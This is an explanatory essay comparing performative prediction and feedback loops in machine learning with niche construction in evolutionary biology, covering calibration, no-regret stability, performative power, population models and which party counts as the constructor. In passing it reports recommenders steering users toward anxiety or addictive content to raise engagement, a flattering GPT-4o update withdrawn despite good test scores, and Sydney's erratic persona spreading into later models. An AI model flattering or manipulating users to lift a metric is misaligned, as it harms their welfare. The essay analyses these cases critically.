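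In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) supplied a method that produces calibrated forecasts. Of the events it gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent happen. This holds both overall and within each of a chosen collection of groups, however abruptly outcomes react to the forecasts. The outcomes must stay within a fixed range, and the forecasts may influence outcomes but not the features that the model sees.

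Perdomo then showed that forecasts can have such accuracy and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the example, an event's true probability is always one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if it is above 50. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it will be right on average. The average squared error is then about 1/4, no better than for guessing the result of a fair coin toss.

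A forecaster who always announces 0 per cent does far better. The event then happens 1 per cent of the time, and the average squared error is 0.01. Always announcing 100 per cent makes the event happen 99 per cent of the time and gets the same score. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. Accuracy alone can't determine which way to steer, however. If the event were a student dropping out of school, the two forecasts would have the same squared error, even though almost everyone would stay under the first and almost everyone would leave under the second.

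The example is extreme, since few real forecasts could make an event almost certain merely by announcing it. Still, it shows that an auditor who finds that a model's predictions match what happened in every group has learned little about whether the model's influence is harmless, or even whether it has any.

### Stability under any distribution map

If no single stable model exists, a firm can still achieve stability by mixing several. Farina and Perdomo proved that this is always possible, using a standard idea from online learning, where a model updates as data arrive. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even against an opponent who picks the data after seeing the model.

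A no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even against an adversary, and people who respond to a deployed model can be no worse than that. Suppose a firm runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then serves each person one of the T models, picked at random. On the data this mixture produces, no single model would beat it by more than the average regret. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond. It compares the losses in the data actually seen with the losses expected from each deployment. Those differences cancel out on average, leaving only the regret.

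In the cutoff example, if the firm retrains only on the latest data, the model's prediction swings between 0 and 1 forever. If the firm instead retrains on all the data it has seen, the zeros and ones average out, and the prediction settles close to 1/2. Its squared error falls from 1 to about 1/4, the best available. Many common methods, including gradient descent, have the no-regret property, and Farina and Perdomo suggest that this helps explain why ordinary training doesn't produce runaway feedback.

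Their result also covers several firms that influence the same population, and systems with memory, such as a music service whose past playlists still shape what people want. One simple way to model memory is

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ),

so that the data move only a fraction α of the way to their new state each round. With α = 0.1, a new model has had about two-thirds of its eventual effect after ten rounds. Farina and Perdomo need no such formula, and they allow the data to depend on past models in any way at all.

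For a system with memory, stability guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arrived, even if the data never stop changing. A music service could keep changing its listeners' tastes for years and still meet the definition, as long as its predictions kept up with them. Farina and Perdomo also acknowledge that a stable solution can have the highest performative risk of all, and they leave open when stability and optimality coincide.

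Another obstacle is the number of models a firm has to try on real people. With a general convex loss, the no-regret route takes about four times as many deployments to halve the error. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number of deployments to roughly d · log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the error the firm will tolerate, so halving the error adds a fixed number of deployments proportional to d. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. If ρ is 1 or less, the firm can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model.

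The reduction in deployments is large for small models. Farina and Perdomo say that a large social media platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. That might be enough for a system with a handful of adjustable settings, but for a recommender with a million parameters the formula gives at least a million deployments. The theorem also requires a convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have.

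### Errors that vanish or spread without limit

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, follow the loop from another side. They track a probability density, fₜ, which each round of training and use turns into the next one. In the simplest version of their model, every round squeezes or stretches the original density:

fₜ(x) = ψₜ · f₀(ψₜ · x).

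If ψₜ grows without limit, the density shrinks to a point at zero. For example, a bell curve's standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.05 when ψₜ reaches 100. If ψₜ falls towards zero, the density spreads so thinly that any fixed interval ends up with almost none of the probability. If ψₜ approaches a nonzero constant, the density settles into a fixed shape.

For prediction problems, this density is that of the model's errors. Veprikov and colleagues tested the theory on 2,000 synthetic cases with simple regression models. At each step they replaced one case, using either its true outcome or the model's prediction plus random noise. When every replacement copied the prediction exactly, the errors shrank towards zero. When every replacement used the prediction plus noise with three times the variance of the model's current errors, the errors grew without limit. When only a tenth of the replacements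 used predictions, with moderate noise, the spread of errors stayed about the same.

The shrinking case would look like success on any measure of accuracy. If a website estimated house prices and sellers came to ask for exactly what it suggested, its estimates would become nearly perfect because the market had started copying them. The falling error would contain no information about what the houses were worth.

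The mathematics describes what happens once ψₜ is known, but its value isn't given for real platforms. Synthetic regressions can't show which of the three patterns a news site or a housing market would follow, though they suggest that it depends on how many people rely on the predictions and how closely those people follow them.

### How much power a platform has

A loop matters more when the firm behind it can move people further. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a measure of this. For each person u, let z(u) be the person's current data and z_f(u) the data the person would have if the firm took action f, such as deploying a different ranking model. The firm's performative power is

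P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

The function dist measures how far apart two sets of data are, and the investigator chooses it to suit the question. For example, to study how a video site influences viewing of radical content, z could be the hours each viewer spends on such videos and dist the difference in hours. The measure counts change in either direction, so a site that could halve that viewing has power in the same sense as one that could double it.

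Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate learning from steering. A firm learns when it fits its model to the data it already has, and steers when it also uses the model to move people towards data it would prefer, for instance by recommending addictive videos to viewers who are prone to them. They prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering, so a firm with very little of it can do almost no better than ordinary training. Regulators can examine a firm's performative power without knowing what the firm intends or how its software works.

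In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each person differently. Competition reduces that power, which can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. But the people in this model are rational and know what they want from the service. Someone whose tastes have shifted gradually may see no reason to leave, so competition may protect people less from that kind of influence than the theorem implies.

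Measuring performative power exactly would require trying every action open to the firm, but the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues propose using the effect of an item's position on the page, which many studies of digital platforms have already estimated. If moving an item up one slot brings it more clicks, a firm that can reorder the page has at least a corresponding amount of power over what people click. This measures people's immediate response to the layout. Google's long-running comparison of ad users came closer to measuring the influence that builds up over time.

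## Niche construction: how organisms and cultures change what selects them

A distribution map makes a model's data depend on the model. Decades earlier, the Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin had proposed a similar correction to the usual picture of evolution. He wrote that picture as two equations:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E).

Lewontin argued that organisms and their environment change each other. If O is the state of the organisms and E is the state of their environment, then dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(O, E). The second equation includes O because organisms alter their surroundings as they live in them. It replaces dE/dt = g(E), in which the environment changes independently of the organisms.

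The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee named this process niche construction in 1988. In *Niche Construction* (2003), Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman count any change organisms make to a niche through "their metabolism, their activities, and their choices" as niche construction. A niche here means all the selection pressures a population faces, so an animal can change its niche by moving elsewhere as well as by building or digging.

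Richard Dawkins had already called the beaver's dam an "extended phenotype", an effect of beaver genes outside the beaver's body. On that view, genes for dam-building spread because dams help the beavers that carry those genes. Odling-Smee and his colleagues asked how the dam affects selection on the beaver's other genes, such as those for its teeth and tail.

### Ecological inheritance

An organism's effect on its surroundings can influence evolution only if it recurs or lasts. A spider's web may last less than a day, but spiders inherit the tendency to build another, so nearly every generation lives with webs. This has probably favoured traits suited to life on a web. For example, some African spiders of the genus *Cyclosa* build dummy spiders on their webs, probably to distract the birds that hunt them.

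The effects of earthworms last much longer. Odling-Smee and colleagues report that worms in temperate grassland can consume up to 90 tons of soil per hectare each year. Earthworms had aquatic ancestors, and they still have freshwater kidneys and few of the bodily adaptations expected of a land animal. They manage on land because they solve their water and salt problems by tunneling, secreting mucus and dragging leaves underground. A young worm starts life in soil that many generations have already changed.

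Soil modified by worms is an ecological inheritance, the changed environment that one generation leaves to the next. It resembles inherited property more than inherited genes. A worm gets its genes once, from its parents, but it can benefit at any age from the digging of worms it isn't related to. Unlike genes, the soil can be passed on without being copied, as long as it lasts.

Organisms' small effects on their environments can add up over long periods. Photosynthesising bacteria helped to produce an atmosphere that is 21 per cent oxygen, which many later organisms evolved to breathe. Some leading mid-twentieth-century biologists, including George Gaylord Simpson and Theodosius Dobzhansky, nevertheless thought that the effects of species other than humans were too weak or too brief to matter.

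### Counteractive and inceptive construction

Counteractive niche construction cancels a change in the environment. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (2017) gives the example of *Anolis* lizards, which seek out warmer spots when their surroundings are too cold and so partly offset the selection for bodies that work better in the cold. People do the same with fire, clothing and shelter. Mammals in warm climates tend to have smaller bodies and larger extremities than those in cold ones. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) predicts that if such technology shields people from the climate, humans and their extinct relatives should follow this pattern less closely than other mammals do, and later groups less closely than earlier ones.

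In inceptive niche construction, organisms start a change in their environment. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine, which gives it food it couldn't otherwise reach. The habit probably favours a bill that can handle a tool over the long, sharp bill of a true woodpecker. Dairy farming is the best-known human case. Most mammals stop digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, after infancy. Once some human populations kept cattle for milk, genes for digesting lactose in adulthood spread among them.

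### What culture adds

What a finch learns by itself is lost when it dies, but human practices outlive the people who start them. Human practices also spread faster than genes and build on one another, as printing and libraries built on writing.

When people's own practices cause a problem, they can change their practices again, or natural selection can change their genes. In West Africa, Kwa-speaking farmers cut clearings in the rainforest to grow yams. Rain collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in the standing water, and malaria became more common. The farmers had no technology for controlling the disease. Instead, the sickle-cell gene became more frequent because one copy gives some protection against malaria, although a child who inherits two copies has sickle-cell disease.

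Draining the pools would have removed a source of the disease, whereas the genetic response left the pools and mosquitoes in place and changed the people, with continuing harm to some of their children.

### How the population model works

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman introduced the basic mathematical model in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996). The model has two genes. The first has versions E and e, and carriers of E build up a resource. The second has versions A and a, and which is better to have depends on how much of the resource there is. In a hypothetical beaver population, E could be a tendency to build large dams, the resource could be deep water, and A could be a tail shape that helps only in deep water.

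The amount of the resource, R, runs from 0 to 1. It equals the average frequency of E over the last *n* generations:

R = (1/n)(xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₙ₊₁),

where xₜ is the frequency of E in generation *t*. An animal with two copies of A gains εR in fitness, one with two copies of a gains ε(1 − R), and one with a copy of each gains ε√(R(1 − R)). The number ε sets how strongly the resource affects fitness. If it is positive, these terms favour A when R is above 0.5 and a when R is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all three are equal.

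The unusual results come from the averaging. We can see why in an exaggerated case where *n* = 10 and every beaver starts building in generation 1 and stops after generation 15.

| Generation | Share that build | Resource R | Favoured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | a |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 18 | 0 | 0.7 | A |
| 21 | 0 | 0.4 | a |

For the first few generations of building, the water is still mostly shallow, so A continues to decline. This delay is part of what biologists call inertia. After the building stops, the old dams keep the water deep and A keeps spreading for several generations, which is called momentum. In the full model, selection on the building gene can also stop or reverse while the second gene keeps evolving in its old direction.

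Inertia lasts longer if A has become rare in the meantime. Suppose A is down to one in a thousand when it starts to give its carriers a 20 per cent advantage and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each animal has only one copy of the gene. A then needs about 26 generations to reach 10 per cent of the population but only about 24 more to reach 90 per cent, so its frequency changes very little for a long time and then rises rapidly.

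A small change in behaviour can also reverse the direction of selection. In a fuller version of the model, the resource renews itself and the first trait may deplete it, as grazing depletes pasture:

Rₜ = k₁Rₜ₋₁(1 − cxₜ) + k₃.

Here k₁ is the share of the resource that would last from one generation to the next without grazing, *c* is the damage from grazing and k₃ is natural renewal. With one set of values from the 2001 paper (k₁ = 0.9, c = 0.5, k₃ = 0.1), R settles at about 0.53 if 20 per cent of the population graze and at about 0.47 if 25 per cent do. That small increase in grazing takes R below 0.5, so the resource favours a instead of A.

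A beaver that puts effort into building may do worse than a neighbour that uses the same pond without helping. A gene for building can spread despite this disadvantage if its effects stay local. Silver and Di Paolo (2006), in *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, simulated individuals spread out in space, with one gene (E) for building up a resource and another (A) that helps its carriers when the resource is plentiful. The resource is plentiful where builders are common, so A does well there, and A and E tend to occur in the same individuals. As A spreads it carries E along, even though E itself gives no advantage. This association would be much harder to sustain if builders and non-builders everywhere shared the resource equally.

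### When the building is learned

In the 2001 paper, E becomes a practice that children learn from their parents, while A and a remain genes. All of a couple's children follow the practice if both parents do, and none do if neither parent does. If only one parent follows it, a fraction *b* of the children take it up. When *b* is one half, learning alone doesn't change how common the practice is, and the results are mostly the same as in the genetic model.

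If *b* differs from one half, a harmful practice can take over. In an example from Laland and colleagues, two versions of a cultural trait have fitnesses of 1.1 and 0.9, but three-quarters of the children in mixed families adopt the less fit version. While that version is rare, nearly everyone who has it has a partner without it. Learning then multiplies its frequency by 1.5 in each generation, while its lower fitness multiplies it by about 0.82. The less fit version therefore grows by about 23 per cent a generation at first, and eventually replaces the fitter one.

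Learning usually shortens the delays, because a practice can spread faster than a gene. But if children prefer the practice only slightly, R may take many generations to pass 0.5, and selection acts against A throughout. In some runs, the frequency of A fell below one in ten million before conditions began to favour it. A small population could lose A entirely by then, leaving it unable to respond genetically to the new conditions.

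According to the paper, R needs to be a separate variable because standing water depends on rainfall as well as yam farming, so the number of yam farmers isn't enough to predict how common the sickle-cell gene should be. Laland and his co-authors suggest using both to predict the gene's frequency from region to region. They chose most of the model's numbers to explore what could happen and did not estimate them from a real population, so the results show that these effects are possible, but not how common they are.

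As evidence that culture has made people less dependent on local conditions, they cite a study of 277 African societies in which most cultural traits matched the societies' linguistic history better than their ecology. This fits their argument that people adapt largely to conditions they have created, but it could equally mean that children copy their parents' customs whether or not those customs suit the place.

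In later models, both traits can be cultural. In *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012) let one learned trait change the social environment in which another spreads, and compared their model with earlier work on religion and family size. They found that every combination of the traits can persist when selection operates and people tend to choose partners like themselves.

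### A simulation with somewhere else to go

These models treat the population as sharing one environment. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated up to 100 niches arranged from south to north, each with a number for its quality. A better niche could hold more agents. Every agent had genes for the quality it preferred, how much variation it could tolerate, how fast its genes mutated, and how much it raised or lowered the quality of a niche where it reproduced.

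With a single niche, the population died out in all ten runs. The agents had degraded the niche in five runs and improved it in the other five. Improvement was dangerous because it changed conditions faster than the agents could adapt.

When there were many niches, agents could leave one they had spoiled and return after it recovered. In one run, the population moved back and forth like this for many cycles. More niches made extinction less likely but didn't prevent it. Four of ten runs ended in extinction with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. These counts contradict the paper's discussion section, which states that populations went extinct only where there was a single niche.

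Nisioti and Moulin-Frier also stress that construction stayed within bounds although they did not explicitly penalize it. This was partly because their program limited how much each agent could construct and let half of the accumulated change decay in every generation. At a steady rate of construction, the total could never exceed twice what one generation added. A population would not have the same chance to recover from damage that doesn't fade, such as the loss of a species.

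### Is it a process of evolution?

Odling-Smee and his co-authors called niche construction the second major participant in evolution after natural selection. Manning and Godfray (2004) reviewed their book in *Niche Markets*, describing it as a work of advocacy and remarking, "Bold claims indeed." Ten years later, Laland and four sceptics co-wrote a paper to establish where they disagreed.

In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), the sceptics first object that the definition of niche construction covers everything an organism does. It includes the layer of warm air around a mammal and the change in soil chemistry when its body decays. They find this hard to reconcile with the claim that biologists have neglected the subject, since much existing research on mating, social behaviour and coevolution would then be about niche construction.

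Laland replies that the definition is broad because trivial-looking effects can turn out to matter. Snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside limestone, and they have to eat the rock to reach them. They turn roughly a ton of it per hectare into soil each year, enough to affect the whole desert ecosystem. Laland adds that researchers should apply the label only where it helps them. Discarded shells, for example, are worth treating as niche construction if other animals use them or if they pile up enough to affect later generations.

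Laland and colleagues give a more usable test in their 2016 introduction to the subject. The organism must significantly change its environment, and the change must affect selection on that organism or another. To show that evolution followed, a researcher must also find a population that evolved in response. Many familiar examples lack this last kind of evidence, because biologists have shown that an animal builds something but not that its building changed any population's evolution.

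The other complaint is that niche construction is a cause of selection, not a process of evolution. The sceptics define evolution as change in gene frequencies and recognise four processes that produce it: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift, which is change by chance. On this view, dairy farming made it useful for adults to digest milk, and natural selection then spread that ability, just as it spreads other useful traits after a change in the climate.

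Laland rejects the comparison with climate. Weather changes aren't regularly connected to what organisms need or do, whereas farmers use knowledge to keep cattle and repeat the practice for generations, which pushes selection in a consistent direction. He would call anything that systematically biases the direction or speed of evolution an evolutionary process. The two sides also disagree about whether niche construction tends to make environments suit the organisms doing it.

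Laland argues that niche construction has proved a useful concept. Some biologists long believed that the genes for digesting milk had spread before dairy farming, and he credits researchers sympathetic to his approach with showing that the farming came first. The sceptics reply that standard theory explains either order equally well, so the correction doesn't count against it. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (2022) gives Laland some support with a later model, in which construction can change how fast a trait evolves even if it leaves selection on the trait unchanged. This makes construction worth including in the equations, though it doesn't settle whether to call it a process.

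Both sides accept that organisms change their environments, that these changes can outlast the organisms, and that standard theory can handle the consequences. They also agree that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory couldn't, in principle, have made. A sceptic can therefore treat R as an ordinary changing environment and still get the same momentum and inertia, because those follow from averaging over past generations. The definition of niche construction is so broad that a biologist can infer almost nothing about what will happen to a species from knowing only that it constructs its niche. The biologist would also need to know how long the changes last and which traits depend on them.

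## Which part of the AI case corresponds to which part of the biological case

Comparing an AI system with a niche-constructing species requires deciding what corresponds to the species. For the news site, it could be the recommender, the site's users or the company that runs the site.

| | The model as constructor | People as constructors | The firm as constructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Users, their tastes and the data they leave | The tools, media and institutions people live with, including AI | Customers, rivals, investors and regulators |
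| What does the selecting | Training, and the tests that decide which version to keep | People's choices about what to copy, buy or abandon; over many generations, natural selection | Markets, investors and the law |
| What successors inherit | Parameters and code; altered users and logs | Knowledge, tools and institutions | Skills, software, data and customers' habits |
| What counts as success | A low loss or a high metric | Survival and reproduction, or a chosen standard such as well-being | Profit, growth or staying in business |

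Suppose the reader who has become worried about crime opens another burglary story. If the model is the constructor, its environment now suits it better, because her clicks are easier to predict. If she and her fellow readers are the constructors, their niche may have got worse. For the firm, whether the change is an improvement depends on whether her extra clicks earn more than her anxiety eventually costs it. An argument that moves from farmers restoring their fields to recommenders restoring their users' tastes treats humans as the constructors at first and the recommender as the constructor later.

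### The model as constructor

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats language models as organisms and the text they train on as their environment. Models now write some of that text, so earlier models help make the environment of later ones. Dalla Riva calls this a niche-construction problem and warns that later models may become faithful to a world that models have partly made. Dalla Riva doesn't put this feedback loop into equations, which would require combining the paper's account of a population of models with an account of how the world changes.

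Dalla Riva compares a training run, in which gradient descent adjusts a single model, to an organism's development. In this comparison, selection takes place between whole models, when people copy or build on some and drop others. If new models resemble the ones they came from but vary, and those that do well in use are more likely to be copied, the models form a Darwinian population.

Selection can favour something that training does not directly reward. In one of Dalla Riva's experiments, each tiny language model had a heritable setting that determined how much of the code in its training text kept its brackets. The models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, but selection favoured those that predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with shuffled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89. This resembles the outer loop in Krueger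 and colleagues' experiments, except that here selection changed how the training data was prepared. The models' own output never entered that data, so the experiment shows selection among models without niche construction.

Dalla Riva thinks the conditions for this kind of selection are more plausibly met in the laboratory than in the commercial market. One condition is that the environment stays roughly stable while selection works, which may not hold if models quickly change their own environment.

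*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* makes the comparison more confidently, counting both Claude Code and AI-assisted improvements to training software as niche construction. In one project, AI agents contributed 110 optimisations in 12 hours to a program for training small language models. The agents plainly changed their surroundings, but to meet the test that Laland and colleagues set for biologists, someone would also have to show that the altered code affects which later models do well.

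Recommenders may meet that test more easily. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people select among AI algorithms while the algorithms shape what people prefer. A recommender that changes its users' tastes therefore also changes the standard they will use to judge later recommenders.

The mathematics of retraining also fits this view. In the basic version of performative prediction, the data depend only on the currently deployed model, so each model creates its own environment, as a spider does when it spins a new web. If earlier models still affect the data, as when a music service has shaped its listeners' tastes for years, the changed audience is an ecological inheritance, like soil changed by earlier generations of earthworms.

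### People as constructors

People have always grown up among tools and customs that others made, and AI is now one of those tools. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* defines a niche as a person's or group's settled way of dealing with their surroundings, and a disruptive technology as one that interrupts or overturns it. The disruption may last for millennia, as when the control of fire changed human diets and bodies, or for a moment, as when a phone notification breaks someone's concentration.

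The paper adds that the people who have to adapt to a niche often didn't construct it. They can alter their surroundings, move elsewhere or adjust themselves. A reader who dislikes her news feed could change its settings, leave the site or get used to it. Whether the result suits her depends on the standard, which could be her autonomy, her well-being or her performance at some task, and niche construction theory doesn't supply that standard.

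In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argued that intelligent machines alter all three parts of cultural evolution: which ideas and practices exist, how they pass from person to person, and which ones people keep. One of their examples is the board game Go. The quality of professionals' moves, as judged by a program stronger than any human, barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo had changed the players' niche, and they responded by adopting some of its strategies and also developing moves unlike either AlphaGo's or those of earlier players.

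Pedreschi and colleagues define human-AI coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They give neither side the role of constructor, so either the model or its users could be treated as the organism. To learn which side influenced the other, a researcher would need to know both what the system recommended and what people chose next, but they report that the available data typically contain only the choices.

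The same uncertainty affects the debate about filter bubbles, in which personalised media supposedly cut people off from opposing views. Werner, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, treats them as a cognitive niche gone wrong. He uses the term "cognitive confinement" for cases where a person's niche actively blocks access to some sources of information, problems and solutions. This describes the inhabitant's situation well but leaves room for dispute about who built the niche. Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022), in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*, observe that empirical researchers have treated filter bubbles as the work of algorithms, and focus instead on people's own cognitive limits and their experience of the technology. Brinkmann and colleagues report that researchers increasingly recognise the role of users' own choices. If those choices are the main cause, users are constructing their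 own confinement, with the recommender as their tool.

*Cognition spaces* (2026) speculates that a person and an AI system could together become a new unit of selection, under pressures increasingly opaque to human values. If that happened, asking which of the two corresponds to the organism in niche construction would make little sense.

### The firm as constructor

Amazon began as a small online bookshop that worked outside the norms of the book trade. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* describes how Amazon's growth changed the market until it suited Amazon better than traditional bookshops, many of which closed. The company altered its environment, and this affected which companies survived.

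*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* applies the same idea to AI laboratories, calling them the "organisms" of its framework. The laboratories compete for capital, computing power, talent and data, and put pressure on one another through benchmarks and market position. Brinkmann and colleagues also treat companies, universities and nation states as units on which cultural selection acts.

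If the firm is the constructor, a model is one of its practices, as yam growing was a practice of the Kwa-speaking farmers. This is the closest match to cultural niche construction, because the constructor is a group of people who learn, teach and abandon ways of doing things. It also covers decisions that no model makes, such as which loss to use and when to retrain. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update is simple to describe this way, since customers complained about a practice and the company dropped it. It is awkward to describe with the model as constructor, because the update had done well in its test.

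The match is looser for selection. There are few large AI firms, they don't have offspring, and they copy one another freely. A firm can also survive many bad practices if its good ones bring in enough money.

### Hard cases

Auto-induced shift requires only that a learner change its own future data, whereas niche construction requires an effect on selection. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

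A recommender that a firm deploys once and never retrains can still cause auto-induced shift. If it makes readers more anxious, their clicks in June will differ from their clicks in January because of its recommendations. If the firm then closes the site and deletes the logs, the shift affects no later model, so there has been no niche construction if the model is treated as the constructor.

A model that never changes can still alter the environment of other models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the example of Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney's behaviour became part of general culture and entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, and commercial developers usually modify their products to prevent it. The harm has been small,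 but one chatbot changed both what later models learn from and what their developers select against. This is niche construction in the broad sense that includes effects on others.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, so it has no data distribution in the relevant sense, even though it controls its future readings more tightly than any recommender controls its clicks. Nor does the room's warmth affect which thermostats exist. The household that installs the thermostat is practising counteractive niche construction, as people do with fire and clothing. But a thermostat that learned from the household's adjustments could help create the preferences it learned. If it kept the house at 22 degrees all winter, the household might start wearing T-shirts indoors and then ask for 22 degrees.

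The recommender that engineers retrain every day is the clearest case of both, provided it does influence its readers, because the changed readers supply the data for the next day's version. A strict biologist might still object that a single model, updated daily, has no competing variants and so undergoes no selection. Training counts as selection on Seldin's broad view, because it selects among candidate rules, but Dalla Riva's narrower view would require the firm to compare whole models, as it does in an A/B test.

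Reinforcement learners often have the job of changing their surroundings. A robot that tidies a warehouse will meet tidier aisles, so it causes a welcome auto-induced shift whenever it works properly. Whether it also constructs a niche depends on how long the tidiness lasts. Every new robot starts with the same mess in a simulator that resets after each run, but in a real warehouse the next version may train in aisles that the last one tidied and never learn to cope with disorder. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learners should never stop learning if they still receive a measure of their performance and their world is too complex for them to master in advance. A robot of that kind would inherit its own changes, because it would keep learning in the aisles it had tidied.

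AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, shows how greatly auto-induced distributional shift can differ from niche construction. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and used no human games. Its opponent improved because it did, so its own behaviour shifted its data without changing anything outside the computer. AlphaGo had changed human Go a great deal, but the new human games played no part in AlphaGo Zero's training.

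Data can also shift because a system changes what people record. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of software that sends police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers discover more crime wherever they go, their reports feed the next prediction, and the software keeps sending them back. Over time, the recorded pattern of crime departs from the historical one, even if criminals behave as they did before. If the model is treated as the constructor, the records are the environment it has altered. For residents, policing is the part of the niche that has changed.

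### Differences that matter

People choose a model's training loss, including how heavily a fire alarm's errors count, but nobody chooses how much deep water matters to a beaver's fitness. This difference is smaller for the process that determines which models remain in use, because no single person controls all of it. Dalla Riva separates the training loss from the benchmarks, sales and user preferences that decide whether a company builds on a model.

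*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI system's "institutional fitness" as a weighted sum of its capability, trustworthiness, affordability and compliance with national requirements. In its example, a regulated European financial institution gives trust a weight of 0.35, while a start-up gives capability 0.45. This sum measures how well a system suits a buyer, whereas a biologist would count which systems lasted and left successors. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) comes closer to natural selection because its agents train on their own behaviour when it passes a test of survival in their environment. But researchers design that environment, so they strongly influence what survives.

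A recommender's environment also consists of people with interests of their own. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* expects them to adapt strategically. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of online content creators who anticipate what the recommender will distribute most widely. Living environments respond in biology too, as when prey evolve to escape their predators, but people can find out how a system works, complain about it, or pass a law against it. They can also be wronged. A reader who has become needlessly afraid is worse off in a way that a pond filled with silt is not.

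Selection needs variants, and users have rather few AI models to choose from. According to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. If one beaver colony builds badly, others nearby may do better, but a flaw in a model that serves hundreds of millions of people can reach all of them. Brinkmann and colleagues worry that market forces could leave the world with a small number of monolithic models. They also describe the opposite danger, in which models become so personalised that people lose a shared picture of the world. Firms test many versions internally, as YouTube does with its hundred experiments a week. But they discard most of these versions before the public can compare the results, and they use their own metrics to choose which to keep.

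Retraining is also much faster than genetic change. In the earlier example, a rare gene with a 20 per cent advantage took about 50 generations to spread through most of the population. At 25 years a generation, that would take humans 1,250 years, while 50 daily retrainings take about seven weeks. Engineers also often change models deliberately, designing a fix when they see a failure, and laboratories borrow from one another, as Dalla Riva notes. In both respects, AI is more like culture than like genes. It is harder to say how much faster AI changes than culture, because Pedreschi and colleagues found no information on how often platforms retrain their recommenders.

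The difference in speed affects which side is slower to adapt. The Kwa-speaking farmers changed their environment faster than their genes adapted. A recommender can adjust to a change in its readers within a day, but the readers' habits and institutions take longer, so if a mismatch lasts, it is more likely to be because the readers haven't adapted.

An organism poorly fitted to its environment tends to die or leave few offspring, but a recommender with a badly chosen objective may stay in use. Beavers suffer if their dam floods their own lodge, whereas if a news site makes its readers anxious and they click more, the recommender's score goes up and the firm keeps it. Harmful practices can spread in human culture too. In Laland and colleagues' model, children readily adopted the less fit of two traits, but that trait also reduced the number of parents who could pass it on. A recommender's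 harm to its readers counts against it only if they leave, or if somebody measures the harm and has the power to act.

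## What counts as correction when a system also changes what people want

Measuring the harm a recommender does requires deciding what counts as harm. Biologists call a trait adaptive if it helps organisms survive and reproduce, but few people would judge a news recommender by whether it helps its readers do so. They might judge it by welfare, meaning how well readers' lives go, or by endorsement, meaning whether readers would approve of its influence if they were well informed and thought it over. The engineers who train the recommender judge it by its score.

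The same loop can do well by some of these four standards and badly by others. Suppose a video service recommends a chess lesson to a 30-year-old man. He enjoys it and watches more, and a year later he spends every evening and weekend playing chess. The service's score rises because he watches nearly everything it suggests. He has stopped looking for a partner and never has children, so his reproductive fitness is zero. His welfare has probably fallen too, since he sleeps badly and takes every defeat hard. But when a friend asks, he thinks about it and says that being a serious player matters more to him than being content.

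If the service stops showing him chess after ten at night, he may sleep better but resent the interference. That would be a repair by the standard of welfare, but perhaps a new harm by the standard of endorsement. If he came to regret his interest in chess but couldn't stop watching, the score would stay high without his endorsement. And if he married another player and had five children, he could be successful by the standard of reproduction but still be miserable.

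An adaptive correction detects the harm a feedback loop is doing and reduces it, by some stated standard other than the proxy. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update qualifies by the standard of endorsement, since users had objected to the update, even though the update scored better on the test metrics. Google's decision to show fewer mobile ads is a harder case, because people's falling willingness to click on ads also hurt Google. Showing that this change was an adaptive correction would require separate evidence, such as a user survey.

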